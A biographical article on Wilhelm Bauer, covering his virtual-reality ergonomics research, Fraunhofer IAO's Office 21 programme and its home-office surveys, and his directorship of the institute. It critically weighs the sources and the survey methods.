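# Wilhelm Bauer: from work science in Stuttgart to directing Fraunhofer IAO

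## Engineering training and the doctorate on virtual ergonomics

Wilhelm Bauer (born 1957) is a German engineer who has spent his career in Stuttgart studying how companies should design work. He has led the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering (Fraunhofer IAO, after its German initials) since 2013, and until the end of 2022 he was its executive director (*geschäftsführender Institutsleiter*), with overall responsibility for running it. Those dates come from the Rudolf-Diesel-Medaille's *Kurztext* (2025), a profile from the organisers of a German prize for inventors. The profile is hardly an independent source, because Bauer sits on an advisory board there and it shares whole sentences, in translation, with the CV that Fraunhofer IAO publishes.

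### Work science and the Stuttgart institutes

Bauer's field is work science (Arbeitswissenschaft), the German discipline that studies and designs human work. *Was ist Ergonomie?*, an introduction from the Technical University of Munich, lists the subjects it draws on as occupational medicine, psychology, education, technology, law and industrial sociology. For practical use, work scientists gather this knowledge into two bodies of rules. One leans towards social science and covers the design of organisations and work groups. The other is ergonomics, which leans towards engineering and covers the technical design of workplaces and equipment, such as how high a bench should stand or how far a worker should have to reach for a screwdriver. Bauer's doctorate falls within ergonomics, while his later research on offices also covered organisation.

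His employer, the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, is Germany's main organisation for applied research and runs dozens of specialised institutes. They earn much of their income from company contracts and competitive public grants, and the federal and state governments add a base grant. An institute director therefore has to keep finding firms with problems they will pay to solve. Bauer's CV reflects this by listing his 40 years of "acquiring and managing national and European projects" ahead of his publications.

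Fraunhofer IAO dates from 1981. Its first director, the mechanical engineer Hans-Jörg Bullinger, ran it until 2002 and then spent ten years as president of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft. From early on, the institute partnered with the University of Stuttgart's Institute of Human Factors and Technology Management (IAT), whose German name includes the word Arbeitswissenschaft (work science), Bauer's discipline. When Bauer took over in 2013, a notice from the University of Stuttgart, *Managerial change at the Institute of Work Sciences and Technology Management IAT*, called having one head for both institutes a "tried and trusted tradition" that joined basic research at the university to applied science and business practice. About 500 people worked under the joint management then. The figure is now around 680, according to *Empowering you*, Fraunhofer IAO's overview of the institute.

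The pairing also helps IAO researchers earn doctorates, as Bauer did, because Fraunhofer institutes cannot award the degree and a university must examine the thesis.

### Studies and first posts

Accounts of Bauer's first degree differ slightly. According to his current CV, he studied mechanical engineering at the University of Stuttgart. In its press release on his appointment, Fraunhofer IAO (2013) wrote that he studied there with a focus on industrial engineering, work science and data processing. The university's notice lists the same three subjects, but it also lists the same Fraunhofer press officer as a contact, so it adds little independent evidence.

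Librarians keep authority records to tell apart authors who share a name. The one in Index Theologicus, *Bauer, Wilhelm 1957-*, lists his degree as Dipl.-Ing. (Maschinenbau), the traditional German diploma in mechanical engineering. The three subjects mentioned in 2013 were then most likely his specialisations within that degree, which is also the natural reading of "focusing on", though neither 2013 text is explicit. The record lists his occupation as Wirtschaftsingenieur, a word for an engineer with business training. In Germany that is also the name of a separate degree, but the record does not list that degree for him.

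After his studies, Bauer became a research assistant at the university's Institute for Industrial Manufacturing and Factory Operation (IFF). He then moved to Fraunhofer IAO, where he headed the Work Design department and later a Competence Centre for New Work and Virtual Environments. He became deputy director in 2009. His CV lists the posts in this order but doesn't date the early ones.

Fraunhofer's publication database lists *New methods in ergonomic work design* by Bauer and Lorenz (1985), a six-page paper in *Toward the factory of the future*, which Bullinger and Warnecke (1985) edited. The volume holds the proceedings of an international conference on production research at the University of Stuttgart in August 1985, which was also IAO's working conference. The database names the first author only as "Bauer, W." of Fraunhofer IAO, and Bauer is a very common German surname. But the institute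 matches, and so does the subject, which Wilhelm Bauer took up in his thesis twelve years later. He is very probably the author, and if so, he had reached IAO by his late twenties.

### Planning a workplace that does not exist yet

The thesis addresses a problem of timing. A factory planner fixes the height of a bench, the position of the parts bins and the space around a machine months before anyone works there. If the bench is too low or the bin too far away, the workers discover it after the company has bought the equipment. Such mistakes are cheapest to correct on the drawing, but at that stage no one has worked at the bench and noticed them.

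Fraunhofer IDMT's *Development of an ergonomics analysis tool in virtual reality for planning workplaces*, a project description written long after Bauer's thesis, reports that manufacturers still rarely analyse ergonomics at the planning stage. They share plans as written descriptions, paper drafts and slides, so the people who will run the plant have little chance to contribute their practical knowledge, and later changes take a lot of time and money.

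Bauer (1996), in *Virtual reality as a tool for rapid prototyping in work design*, based his argument on speed. He observed that some products now stayed on the market for less time than they had taken to develop. Companies had to bring out more new products and plan faster, and he expected "co-operative, virtual planning and design" to make a decisive contribution. This was more a business argument than a health one. It suited an institute funded partly by industrial contracts, and it gave managers a reason to pay for ergonomics even if workers' health did not concern them.

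Planners already had several tools. The simplest was a table of body measurements, which lists dimensions such as arm length or eye height by percentile. A woman at the 5th percentile for height is taller than only 5% of women. The usual rule is to set reaches for small people and clearances for large ones, so that nearly everyone can use the workplace. Tables are quick and cheap, but they give one dimension at a time, and a person at work bends, twists and reaches in several directions at once.

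Video somatography put a real body back into the plan. One camera films a person, a second films a drawing or a scale model of the workplace, and a mixer lays one picture over the other at matching scale. The planner can then watch on a screen whether the person's hand gets to the lever. West German planners used the method with some success in the 1980s, and IAO had a hand in it: Bauer and Kern (1985), in *Video-Somatographie als Methode der Arbeitsplatzgestaltung*, presented it as a method of workplace design to readers of a production engineering journal. (The first author is again "Bauer, W.")

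Computer models of the human body were the third option. A British program, SAMMIE, offered one by the early 1980s, and a German program, FRANKY, followed. As planners moved from the drawing board to computer-aided design (CAD), they tended to leave out ergonomics because the new software gave them few usable tools for it. One remedy was to connect ergonomics with CAD. Dieter Lorenz, probably the co-author of the 1985 paper, developed and evaluated a combined method in his book *CAD-Video-Somatographie* (1989). Engineers hoped that such systems would eventually let planners assess physical load, required strength and assembly time as well as whether the worker fitted.

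With all of these tools, the planner saw the workplace from outside, as a flat picture. The person in front of the video camera could see the workplace only on a monitor, and a computer figure moved only as its operator directed.

### SYVERA

In virtual reality, the user wears a headset with a small display for each eye, sensors track the head and often a hand, and a computer redraws the scene as the user moves. The equipment was new and expensive in the early 1990s. When a sister institute in Darmstadt started research on virtual reality in 1991, it needed a government grant to get a graphics computer, a data glove and a headset.

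Bauer's thesis applied this technology to ergonomics. Springer published it in the year of the doctorate as Bauer (1997), *Entwicklung eines Systems zur virtuellen ergonomischen Arbeitsgestaltung* ("Development of a system for virtual ergonomic work design"). It has 160 pages and 13 tables and is volume 257 of a series that the Stuttgart institutes shared. The system was called SYVERA, evidently from the first letters of the German title. The German National Library files the book under the keywords work design, ergonomics, virtual reality and system design. The last keyword marks it as an engineer's thesis, whose main product was a planning system rather than findings about workers.

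Library catalogues give no abstract, equipment list or trial results for SYVERA. Related papers by Bauer and his colleagues describe the general approach, and some cover later systems. They are evidence of the group's aims, but only indirect evidence of what SYVERA could do.

In *Enhancement of the quality design of buildings by the use of virtual reality*, Bauer and Schneider (1996) pointed to the limits of CAD for people who plan buildings and stressed the advantages of virtual reality for communication. They argued that it lets a planner quickly show several versions of a design to different audiences and let them choose. The same should hold for a workbench. An experienced assembler may get little from a technical drawing but will notice at once that a shelf is in the way.

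The other advantage concerns the body, and an invented example makes it concrete. Suppose a worker fits covers to pumps. The planner puts the screw bin 50 cm in front of the worker's shoulder, 40 cm to the side and 20 cm below it, and the body tables say that a small worker can grasp things up to 62 cm from the shoulder. Each of the three figures is under 62, so a planner who checks them singly will pass the design. But the arm has to cover the straight line from shoulder to bin:

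√(50² + 40² + 20²) = √4500 ≈ 67 cm

The bin is 5 cm out of reach, so the worker has to lean. The worker fetches four screws per pump, one at a time, for 300 pumps per shift, which makes 1,200 leans a day. If the planner moves the bin to 40 cm in front and 30 cm to the side, the distance drops to about 54 cm and the worker no longer has to lean.

A computer model of the body can do this calculation without a headset. Virtual reality helps planners find faults that nobody thought to calculate. A person who goes through the whole job at the virtual bench may find that a clamp hides the last screw hole unless they crane their neck. The planner can then move the clamp and have the person try again before anyone cuts metal. But a tall person can reach a bin that a short colleague cannot, so the test needs people of different sizes or a virtual figure whose size the planner can change.

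Bauer's group later built such a figure. *Virtual human models in product development* (Bauer, Lippmann and Rössler, 2000) describes the design of VirtualANTHROPOS, a virtual human model that the group first used in assembly planning. The planner assembles and disassembles a product in a virtual copy of the production area to learn how much space the job needs and how the body has to move. In the search for the best method and order of assembly, the system accounts for the product's shape and for cramped or hard-to-reach places.

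### How well the method worked

Some of the testing dealt with the headsets themselves. In *Ergonomic issues of virtual reality systems*, Bauer, Riedel and Deisinger (1996) complained that most models reached the market without any proof of their ergonomic quality. They ran experiments with several headsets and with both practised and unpractised users. The measures included comfort, learning speed, concentration, coordination and self-reported fatigue, as well as recordings of brain and heart activity. They also measured the flicker fusion threshold, the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady, which researchers use as a sign of tiredness. The experiments help show whether people could wear the equipment, but not whether using it would help a planner design a better workbench.

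The limited evidence on that second point came from colleagues. Deisinger, Breining and Rößler (2000) described ERGONAUT, another IAO tool for ergonomic analysis in virtual environments, and a pilot project with the tractor maker John Deere in Mannheim. They concluded that the tool had proved useful. But they had built it themselves and called the project only "semi-productive", so the trial was encouraging but fell short of a comparison with the older methods.

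Weight remains a harder problem. In *Virtual Ergonomics*, a more recent conference paper, Pfeffer, Roessler and colleagues agree that virtual reality lets planners assess a workplace very early, and that motion tracking can add data on posture. They warn that virtual reality is poorly suited to assessing lifting, because a real load changes people's posture. A worker who picks up a weightless virtual pump with a straight arm and a relaxed back may stand quite differently when the pump weighs 15 kilos, and that is the posture an ergonomist would most like to get right.

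A well-designed workbench also does not guarantee a good job. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work of the International Labour Organization, states that planners cannot in practice separate the physical design of a workstation from the organisation of the work. It says a good result depends on ergonomic knowledge, a fit with productivity and quality demands, and the participation of the people concerned. Virtual reality can help with participation, but it does not determine how many pumps a worker should finish in an hour or whether the same person should fit covers all day.

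Bauer was interested in using virtual reality to plan offices as well as factories, and had been writing about its use for offices since 1992, five years before the thesis appeared.

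## The Office 21 research programme

Office 21, Fraunhofer IAO's joint research programme with companies on the future of office work, began in 1996, the year before Bauer's thesis appeared in print. Companies pay to belong, and the institute's researchers study how office work is changing and advise them on how to respond. The programme's start date comes from the institute's own description, *Über das Innovationsnetzwerk Office 21®*.

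A change in the nature of work prompted the research. *Arbeitswelten 4.0* (2012), a Fraunhofer IAO study with Bauer as first author, describes a shift from standardised routine tasks to "knowledge work", whose tasks are complex, keep changing and demand more skill and independence. A clerk who processes forms all day needs a desk and good light, but an engineer who spends the morning on a calculation and the afternoon discussing it with four colleagues needs at least two kinds of room, and the company has to decide how many of each to build.

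### Bauer's part in it

In a press release, Fraunhofer IAO (2016) called Office 21 "his" joint project, referring to Bauer. The wording may be generous, since he was executive director at the time and the release also announced an event to mark his 60th birthday. The programme's page doesn't list a founder. The CV that Fraunhofer IAO publishes doesn't mention Office 21, although it lists the competence centre for new work that he once headed. Bauer was certainly close to the programme by 2004, when he and Kern presented it and its demonstration office, the Office Innovation Center, in *Innovationsoffensive Office 21* (Bauer and Kern, 2004). He probably helped to start Office 21 and led it for some time, but the only evidence that it was his project is the wording of his institute's press release.

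Bauer co-wrote *Information Work 2009*, a survey report on office technology, with three others (Kelter, Rief and colleagues, 2009), and was first author of *Arbeitswelten 4.0* (2012). Dieter Spath, who ran the institute before him, edited both. The editorship seems to have come with the director's job, since Bauer took it over when he became director. He edited *Die Rolle der Arbeitsumgebung in einer hyperflexiblen Arbeitswelt* (2014) by Rief, Jurecic and colleagues, *Office Analytics* (2018) by Jurecic, Rief and Stolze, and, with two fellow managers, *Homeoffice Experience* (2020) by Bockstahler, Jurecic and Rief.

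Stefan Rief, Mitja Jurecic, Dennis Stolze and Milena Bockstahler wrote the later studies. They are also the four contacts listed in Fraunhofer IAO's *Projektbeschreibung Forschungszeitraum 2020-2022* (2021), a brochure for prospective partners. Bauer's CV credits him with more than 500 publications but doesn't separate those he wrote from those he edited. The difference matters for Office 21 because his colleagues wrote the two studies with the most informative numbers, one on office design and the other on working from home.

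### What the partners pay for

Companies join for a research phase, which has lasted one or two years. In 2020 the regular fee was €36,000 a year, and partners had to commit for two years. In 2025 large companies paid the same annual fee but could join for twelve months, and small and medium-sized firms paid €20,000, according to Fraunhofer IAO's *Projektbeschreibung Innovationsnetzwerk OFFICE 21®* (2025). IAO promised three research topics for the 2025 phase and offered a fourth only if 15 organisations took part.

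IAO and the partners choose the topics together. The institute then designs each study, which may be a survey, a literature review, a laboratory study or fieldwork in companies. Three times a year everyone meets for two or three days, in Germany or elsewhere in Europe, to discuss progress and visit other firms' offices. Past hosts include LinkedIn in Dublin and the games company Supercell in Helsinki. Partners see results first and can use them at once. The public usually gets extracts during the following phase.

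IAO also tests office equipment in its own Workspace Innovation Lab in Stuttgart, a working office where researchers can install a partner's new desk or lamp and observe how people use it in their normal jobs. Fraunhofer IAO's *The desks of tomorrow* (2016) announced two workplace prototypes, made with Office 21 partners and other companies, for the trade fair ORGATEC. Testing in the lab is useful for finding out that a desk is awkward to adjust, but less useful for showing that it would suit an insurance company, because the people testing it are researchers who study offices.

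The partners include companies that use offices and companies that supply them. Bockstahler, Jurecic and Rief listed sixteen partners in *Homeoffice Experience 2.0* (2022). The carmaker BMW and the railway company Deutsche Bahn run large offices. Haworth, Nurus and Sedus Stoll make office furniture, Waldmann makes lamps, Kyocera sells printers, and CA Immobilien and Commerz Real invest in property. At least ten of the sixteen sell, equip or let offices. If all sixteen paid the regular fee, they paid up to €576,000 a year in total.

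This doesn't mean that the partners buy results. Their interests also conflict, since a landlord wants full offices and an employer may want to give up two floors. But IAO openly promotes Office 21 as a powerful public relations tool for its partners and lists "credibility and neutrality" among the benefits of joining. On the programme's page, it suggests that partners draw on this credibility when they communicate with staff, managers and employee representatives. An employer who wants to replace assigned desks with shared ones could go into talks with the works council with a Fraunhofer study whose topic it had helped to choose.

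### Office design and performance

*Office Analytics* is the largest of the studies. In it, Jurecic, Rief and Stolze asked how companies should design workplaces so that employees are well, satisfied, motivated and productive. More than 13,000 people answered Fraunhofer IAO's anonymous online survey between July 2015 and July 2017.

An older leaflet, Fraunhofer IAO's *Innovationsoffensive Office 21®*, describes the group's model. It starts with the type of work, defined by how much of it people do alone, how easily interruptions disturb them and how new their tasks are. The researchers add how open or enclosed the room is, the equipment, and how freely people can choose where and when they work. They then look for links between these factors and the outcomes of concentration, information flow, well-being and motivation. A room that suits a salesperson on the phone may be bad for the programmer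 at the next desk, and an average over both would hide this difference.

The respondents spent about 15 of every 20 working days in their employer's office and only 1.5 at home. In the office, focused work alone took up 48% of their time and phoning or talking at the desk another 24%. Meetings in meeting rooms took 13% and informal conversation 7%. The conclusion was that companies should plan for types of work and individual needs instead of giving everyone the same desk.

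The time shares alone give companies a good reason to be wary of planning an office mainly as a place to meet. The claims about performance need more caution because all the data came from one questionnaire, in which the same people rated both their rooms and their motivation. If employees in quiet, well-equipped offices report higher motivation, the rooms may be the cause. But firms that spend money on rooms may also pay better, and people who like their job tend to rate the furniture more favourably. Surveying more people wouldn't solve this problem. A company could learn more by moving half of its teams into the new layout six months before the others and comparing the two halves in the meantime.

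After the pandemic, Fraunhofer IAO's *Office Analytics 2.0* (2024) again looked at types of employee, this time at how they use both the office and the home. Fraunhofer IAO reported that about 60% of respondents could choose freely where and when they worked, compared with 33% in the 2018 study.

Some of the results do little to help furniture makers sell their products. Fraunhofer IAO's *Das Büro als Corporate Innovation Hub*, a 2025 study of office presence and creativity, names variety, enjoyment and commitment as the top influences on people's capacity to innovate. All three depend mostly on the job and on management. Other results have a more direct commercial use. The researchers on the 2020–2022 phase reported that agile teams, which work in short cycles and adjust their plans as they go, need their own project room, and said that the property industry would have to provide such rooms,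 with someone to operate them.

The same phase included research on "cognitive environments", offices that use sensors in lamps and laptops to identify the conditions in which each person works best, then adjust light, temperature and sound. Fraunhofer IAO conceded that this might sound a little frightening but reported surprisingly high acceptance among more than 500 potential users. As an example, it said 21.9% would be early adopters of feedback on their own performance, which means almost four in five would not.

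### Working from home

Office 21 already had a survey team and a set of questions when the pandemic emptied offices in 2020. About 2,100 people took part in the first study, according to Fraunhofer IAO's *Working from home experience* (2020). Around 1,700 answered the follow-up between May and August 2021. Bockstahler and colleagues wanted to know what had changed after a year at home and what would bring people back to the office. They asked people where they felt more productive, and used mostly five-point scales to ask about equipment, family duties, interruptions and future plans.

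| Where respondents felt more productive | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 39% | 44% |
| In the office | 18% | 30% |
| No difference | 43% | 26% |

Bockstahler and colleagues headed this result with the statement that perceived productivity at home had risen further. The table supports another reading at least as well. The share who felt more productive in the office grew by 12 points and the share who felt more productive at home by only 5, so the lead of the home shrank from 21 points to 14. Respondents were also comparing the two places, not rating their productivity in each. Someone whose answer changed from "no difference" to "at home" may have got better at working from home, or may have gone back to a noisy office and remembered why they disliked it. Bockstahler and colleagues also wrote that opinion had split into two camps, which is a more accurate description.

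Respondents expected to spend about 11 of 20 working days in the office and 6.5 at home after the pandemic. Colleagues were the main attraction of the office, above all the chance to talk spontaneously and work together. Käfer and colleagues (2022), at IAO's partner institute IAT, reached the same conclusion. Good transport links and good food were the strongest extra incentives.

People who were more satisfied with their equipment at home wanted fewer days in the office. Those who were very dissatisfied with their desk and chair wanted 15 office days a month, while the very satisfied wanted nine. For technology the figures were 17 and 10, though only 41 people were in the most dissatisfied group. Bockstahler and colleagues took this to mean that the quality of the home set-up seems to be decisive for where people choose to work. The causation could just as well run the other way, because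 someone who plans to stay at home three days a week has a good reason to buy a proper chair. Their note on statistics makes this confusion easier, since it wrongly explains a positive correlation as a change in one variable *bringing about* an equal change in the other.

They said the office now has to be worth the commute. They advised companies to provide quiet rooms for focused work, spacious meeting and project rooms that also work for people joining by video, and lounge-like places to meet. The findings on interruptions support the advice on quiet rooms reasonably well, though most of the programme's partners could also help supply what was recommended.

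### Who answered, and how well they could judge

IAO distributed the 2021 survey through its own mailing lists, websites and social media channels. People who follow a work research institute are not typical employees, and those with strong views on working from home had more reason to take part. About 46% of respondents had management responsibility, and 48% worked in a separate study at home. The sample probably underrepresented people such as call centre agents who worked at the kitchen table during lockdown.

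The figures on working days are consistent with this. Respondents to the 2020 survey had worked 2.8 of 20 days at home before the pandemic, according to *The working from home experience*, a summary by IBA, the German office furniture industry's association. In *Office Analytics* the figure was 1.5. Habits may have changed between the two surveys, but the later one may also have attracted people who were used to working at home. This affects the 2022 report, where Bockstahler and colleagues measured a rise of five home days against the *Office Analytics* respondents, a different group of people.

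Other surveys have used better samples. IBA's *The office under pressure* surveyed 1,017 employees who were able to work from home, matched by age and gender to that part of the German workforce. IBA's members sell office furniture, so the survey isn't neutral, but its percentages are a safer guide to what German employees in general think.

Bockstahler and colleagues don't discuss self-selection in the 2022 report. They are more careful about productivity, which they mostly call "perceived", and they warn that working from home can blur the line between work and private life. IAO's answer to concerns about commercial interest is that it runs the studies and chooses the methods itself, and it advertises its "scientific neutrality". That is a reasonable safeguard for the analysis, but it doesn't cover the choice of research questions.

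Self-rated productivity is the weakest point, and a controlled trial offers a check. In *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, Bloom, Han and Liang (2024) divided 1,612 graduate employees of the Chinese travel company Trip.com by date of birth. For six months, those with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others came in all five days. Birthdays are unrelated to diligence or home office equipment, so later differences between the groups most likely came from the working arrangement. Two home days a week is close to what the German respondents expected for themselves.

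The groups did equally well in performance reviews over the next two years and had similar chances of promotion. Programmers in both groups wrote similar amounts of code. But a third fewer people in the hybrid group resigned. Before the trial, managers expected on average that hybrid work would lower productivity by 2.6%, but afterwards they thought it had raised productivity by 1%.

These results are compatible with the German survey. If some people work better at home and others in the office, the effects could cancel out in the average, and people may also save tasks for the place where they do them best. But a company that read the 44% as a forecast of higher output would probably be disappointed. The survey is a better guide to what employees want, and the trial's results are consistent with it on that point, since people who could work from home two days a week were less likely to leave.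 Trip.com is one firm in one country, and its staff were young graduates, so the results might be different at a German public authority.

### The current phase

From July 2025 to June 2026 the researchers worked mainly on what to do with offices that had become too large. They looked at cheap ways to adapt existing buildings to hybrid work and at new uses for empty ones. In another project they set out to develop a formula that would recommend a mix of rooms based on a company's mix of the employee types from earlier studies. They also studied office-like work on the factory floor, which is close to Bauer's original field.

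The latest phase started on 1 July 2026, and IAO has scheduled two more, up to June 2029. Fraunhofer IAO's *Projektbeschreibung* (2026) lists "office simulation" as the theme of all three. The researchers want to model an ordinary day in an office that a company hasn't built yet: who comes in, where they sit, whom they run into and which rooms stay empty. Bauer's thesis addressed the same problem for workbenches.

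The 2021 survey shows why companies might pay for a simulation. In it, 55% of respondents planned to be in the office on Tuesdays and 32% on Fridays. A firm with 200 employees and the same pattern would have 110 people in on Tuesday and 64 on Friday. If it had 110 desks, 46 would be empty every Friday. Having only 85 would save rent but leave 25 people with nowhere to sit on Tuesday. The firm could use a simulation before signing a lease to see what would happen if two teams swapped days.

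IAO says that the model will need only a few key figures from the company, with no sensors and no staff survey. This makes it cheap and avoids tracking employees, but its results will depend mostly on assumptions about how they behave. IAO already promises "robust" decisions and says the tool will be irreplaceable in future, but the same document lists prototypes and the validation of pilot applications as future work. A partner can still check the simulation's predictions by counting the occupied desks after the move, which isn't possible with a survey of how productive people feel.

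## Directing Fraunhofer IAO and the question of his professorship

Bauer became head of Fraunhofer IAO and its university partner, IAT, in the autumn of 2013. He succeeded Dieter Spath, who had directed both institutes for more than ten years and left on 1 October to chair the management board of the engineering company Wittenstein. Bauer had been deputy director of IAO since 2009 and ran its business unit for company development and work design. Anette Weisbecker, a computer scientist who had joined IAO in 1988, became his deputy.

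### The succession

Fraunhofer IAO called Bauer "acting director" in its English announcement. The University of Stuttgart's *Auf Dieter Spath folgt Wilhelm Bauer* (2013) shows that "acting" was correct and not a poor translation of *geschäftsführend* ("executive"). It says in German that he takes over the *kommissarische Leitung* of both institutes, and *kommissarisch* means that someone fills a post until there is a permanent appointment. The university's English notice calls this "provisional management".

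It is less clear when the IAO post became permanent. Fraunhofer IAO's press release *Wilhelm Bauer named as new technology commissioner* (November 2016) simply calls him "director", so the change had probably happened by then. Later profiles omit the provisional phase. A short note by Fraunhofer IAO, for instance, gives his time as executive director as "from 2013 to 2022". The safest wording is that he led the institute from October 2013, at first provisionally.

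The provisional arrangement at IAT ended when Spath returned. By July 2018 he was back in IAO's management, in a "leadership trio" with Bauer and Weisbecker, according to Fraunhofer IAO's *New inquisitive mind for digital product development* (2018). Spath retired in October 2021. Six months later Katharina Hölzle, an industrial engineer who had been professor of IT entrepreneurship in Potsdam, became director of IAT and joined IAO's management. The University of Stuttgart's *Professor Katharina Hölzle appointed as new IAT director* (2022) names Spath, not Bauer, as her predecessor.

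In 2013 both employers praised the tradition of having one person head both institutes, but they did not follow it for a good part of Bauer's directorship.

| Period | Executive director of IAO | Director of IAT |
|---|---|---|
| Until September 2013 | Spath | Spath |
| October 2013 to December 2022 | Bauer, at first provisionally | Bauer provisionally, later Spath again (until October 2021), then Hölzle (from April 2022) |
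| 2023 and 2024 | Oliver Riedel | Hölzle |
| Since January 2025 | Hölzle | Hölzle |

Riedel was executive director between Bauer and Hölzle, who had arrived in the year Bauer stepped down. Riedel had joined the management in June 2018, after 18 years in the car and IT industries, and he also holds a chair at the University of Stuttgart, for information technology in production. He is very probably the Riedel who tested virtual reality headsets with Bauer in 1996, since he worked at IAO before he went into industry and has specialised in virtual methods ever since. Fraunhofer IAO's profile of him gives 2023 to 2024 as his term as executive director. The same sentence also contains "since October 2021", which can't refer to that post if Bauer held it until the end of 2022 and may be left over from a line about another job. Fraunhofer IAO's *Katharina Hölzle* dates the start of her term to January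 2025.

At the end of 2022, Bauer gave up overall responsibility for running Fraunhofer IAO but stayed in its management. In the English version of his CV, the institute mistranslates this as a departure, stating that he has been director since 2013 and "will remain in this position until the end of 2022". The sentence cannot be a forecast, because the same page lists posts that he gave up in 2024. The German wording, preserved in the Rudolf-Diesel-Medaille profile, is *"Seit 2013 leitet Prof. Bauer das Fraunhofer-Institut ..., bis Ende 2022 geschäftsführend"*, which means that he has helped to lead the institute since 2013 and was its executive director until the end of 2022.

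### How much the institute grew

The reported staff figures rose from about 500 in 2013 to about 650 in 2022 and about 700 in 2025, but they don't all cover the same group. The 2013 figure covers everyone under the joint management of IAO and IAT. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Prof. Katharina Hölzle joins the institute management at Fraunhofer IAO* (2022) gives 650 as the size of IAO's teams and doesn't mention IAT's staff in the count.

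The increase over nine years was 30% if the 650 nevertheless included IAT, and larger if it covered IAO alone. For example, if a hypothetical 80 of the original 500 worked for IAT, IAO grew from 420 to 650, or by 55%. So 30% is a reasonable minimum, provided that the press office counted part-timers and student assistants the same way both times.

The increase from 650 to 700 may not reflect real growth. *Wilhelm Bauer, Prof. Dr.-Ing. Prof. e. h*, a profile published by Liebich & Partner, a consultancy whose supervisory board Bauer chairs, already gives the figure as 700, although it still lists him as a member of a European Commission expert group that dates from 2018. Both figures are round numbers for brochures, so a difference of 50 means little. Any growth after 2022 would have come under Riedel and Hölzle.

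A gain of 30% does not stand out within Fraunhofer either. The whole organisation also grew by about 30%, from roughly 23,000 employees in 2013 to more than 30,000 in 2022. Bauer's institute therefore grew at about the same rate, and may have grown faster if its 2022 figure leaves out IAT. Income from companies would be a better test of a Fraunhofer director than headcount, because winning contracts is a large part of the job, but his profiles give only the headcount.

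They also give the number of his publications, which rose faster than the staff. In 2013 IAO credited him with more than 250 scientific and technical papers. The Fraunhofer Group for Innovation Research's *Prof. Dr. Wilhelm Bauer*, written while he was still executive director, gives more than 350, and the figure is now more than 500. That is about 20 a year since 2013, compared with about nine a year before then if his first paper was the one from 1985. Few people write 20 papers a year while running an institute of several hundred people, so he presumably edited or co-wrote many of the newer titles, as with the Office 21 studies.

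### What he started and what he inherited

Most of the projects that IAO linked with its new director in 2013 were already under way. He had built up several of them himself as deputy, so it is hard to separate what he started from what he inherited.

IAO said in 2013 that Bauer had set up the Center for Virtual Engineering (ZVE) in Stuttgart the year before, when Spath was still director. The center gave the institute's researchers a place to develop ideas for using digital technology at work, and it continued the interest in virtual planning that had led to his thesis. By 2013 the two institutes had over 14,000 square metres of offices, laboratories and demonstration centres.

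Bauer's role at Fraunhofer Italia also predates his directorship of IAO. From 2011 to 2024 he was managing director of Fraunhofer Italia, a separate research company under Italian law, based in Bolzano. IAO described him as "actively involved in building up" applied research at the company's Innovation Engineering Center, which implies a large role but not that he founded it. He ran the company alongside the Stuttgart institute for nine years and stayed for two more after Riedel took over as the institute's executive director.

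Credit for "Morgenstadt" ("city of tomorrow") is more widely shared. IAO leads this initiative, which brings together many Fraunhofer institutes to work on sustainable, livable and adaptable cities. In 2013 IAO wrote that Bauer had launched research projects as part of it. But Fraunhofer IAO's *Management team* names Steffen Braun as a "co-initiator" of Morgenstadt. Braun later led the institute's urban systems research and is now one of its two deputy directors. Bauer was an important early backer, and at least one colleague has as good a claim to the idea.

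The 2013 list also included work on electric vehicles. IAO ran projects within a showcase scheme of the state of Baden-Württemberg and was one of 80 partners in a regional electric vehicle research cluster. It had an industry working group on Industry 4.0, the German name for factories whose machines exchange data, and had produced a study on the future of manufacturing. Research on cloud computing was Weisbecker's field.

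The Future Work Lab is one of two things that do date from his years in charge. It isn't on the 2013 list but was running by 2018, when Riedel planned to use it for research on product development and production. In an interview, DWIH New York's *The Role Played by Humans Will Change Considerably*, Bauer described it as both a demonstration centre and a research laboratory. Visitors can see how digital technology may change their jobs, and researchers study how people and machines could divide the work. The lab extends his thesis research on whether a worker could reach the screws to include whether a machine should fit them.

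IAO also expanded in Heilbronn, a city about 50 kilometres north of Stuttgart. In 2019 the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, named after the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, began providing money, offices and laboratories for the institute's work there. The work in Heilbronn later became Bauer's main task.

### What kind of professor he is

Bauer's title has appeared in several forms. In 2013 IAO introduced him as "Hon.-Prof.", short for *Honorarprofessor*. The profile by the Fraunhofer Group for Innovation Research lists him as an "associate lecturer" at the universities of Stuttgart and Hannover. Liebich & Partner uses "Prof. e. h.", and his current CV uses just "Prof.".

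These forms need not contradict each other. A German university gives the title of honorary professor, usually without a salary, to someone who works mainly elsewhere but has a strong professional record and teaches at the university. "Associate lecturer" is probably a translation of *Lehrbeauftragter*, a person whom a university engages to teach particular courses, with or without the title of professor. He could easily have been an honorary professor at one university and an associate lecturer at the other.

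The abbreviation "e. h." stands for *ehrenhalber*, "as an honour". It may just be another way of writing the same honorary professorship, but some German state governments and foreign universities also grant the title of professor as a distinction. None of these profiles names the awarding body or the year, though Bauer had the title by October 2013, when IAO used it in announcing his new job. The University of Stuttgart is the most likely source, since he studied, worked and taught there, but its notice on his appointment doesn't describe him as one of its honorary professors. Until a document from the awarding body turns up, it is fair to call him an honorary professor, but not to specify the University of Stuttgart.

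On this evidence, he did not hold the chair that goes with running IAT. A chair is a full-time, salaried university post with its own staff and responsibility for teaching and examining. Hölzle, for example, who took over the directorship after Spath, teaches ergonomics, product development and technology management at the university and is responsible for its bachelor's and master's programmes in technology management. In IAO's 2013 release, Bauer's name carries only a doctorate, while that of his deputy, Weisbecker, also carries "habil.", for the second thesis or equivalent body of work that German academics traditionally complete to qualify for a professorship.

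His CV lists him as deputy head of IAT from 2013 to 2024 and leaves out the provisional headship. The CV can still be correct, because a deputy who stands in while the top job is empty can formally remain the deputy. Once Spath was back, Bauer had overall responsibility for a Fraunhofer institute in which Spath was a fellow director, while at the university he was Spath's deputy.

The distinction matters for IAO researchers who want a doctorate, because the university has to examine the thesis. Someone who runs both institutes can hire a researcher for a company project and also supervise the resulting thesis. Bauer could offer the project, but he would normally have had to rely on colleagues with chairs for the degree. Since January 2025, one person, Hölzle, has again run both institutes.

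### His posts since 2022

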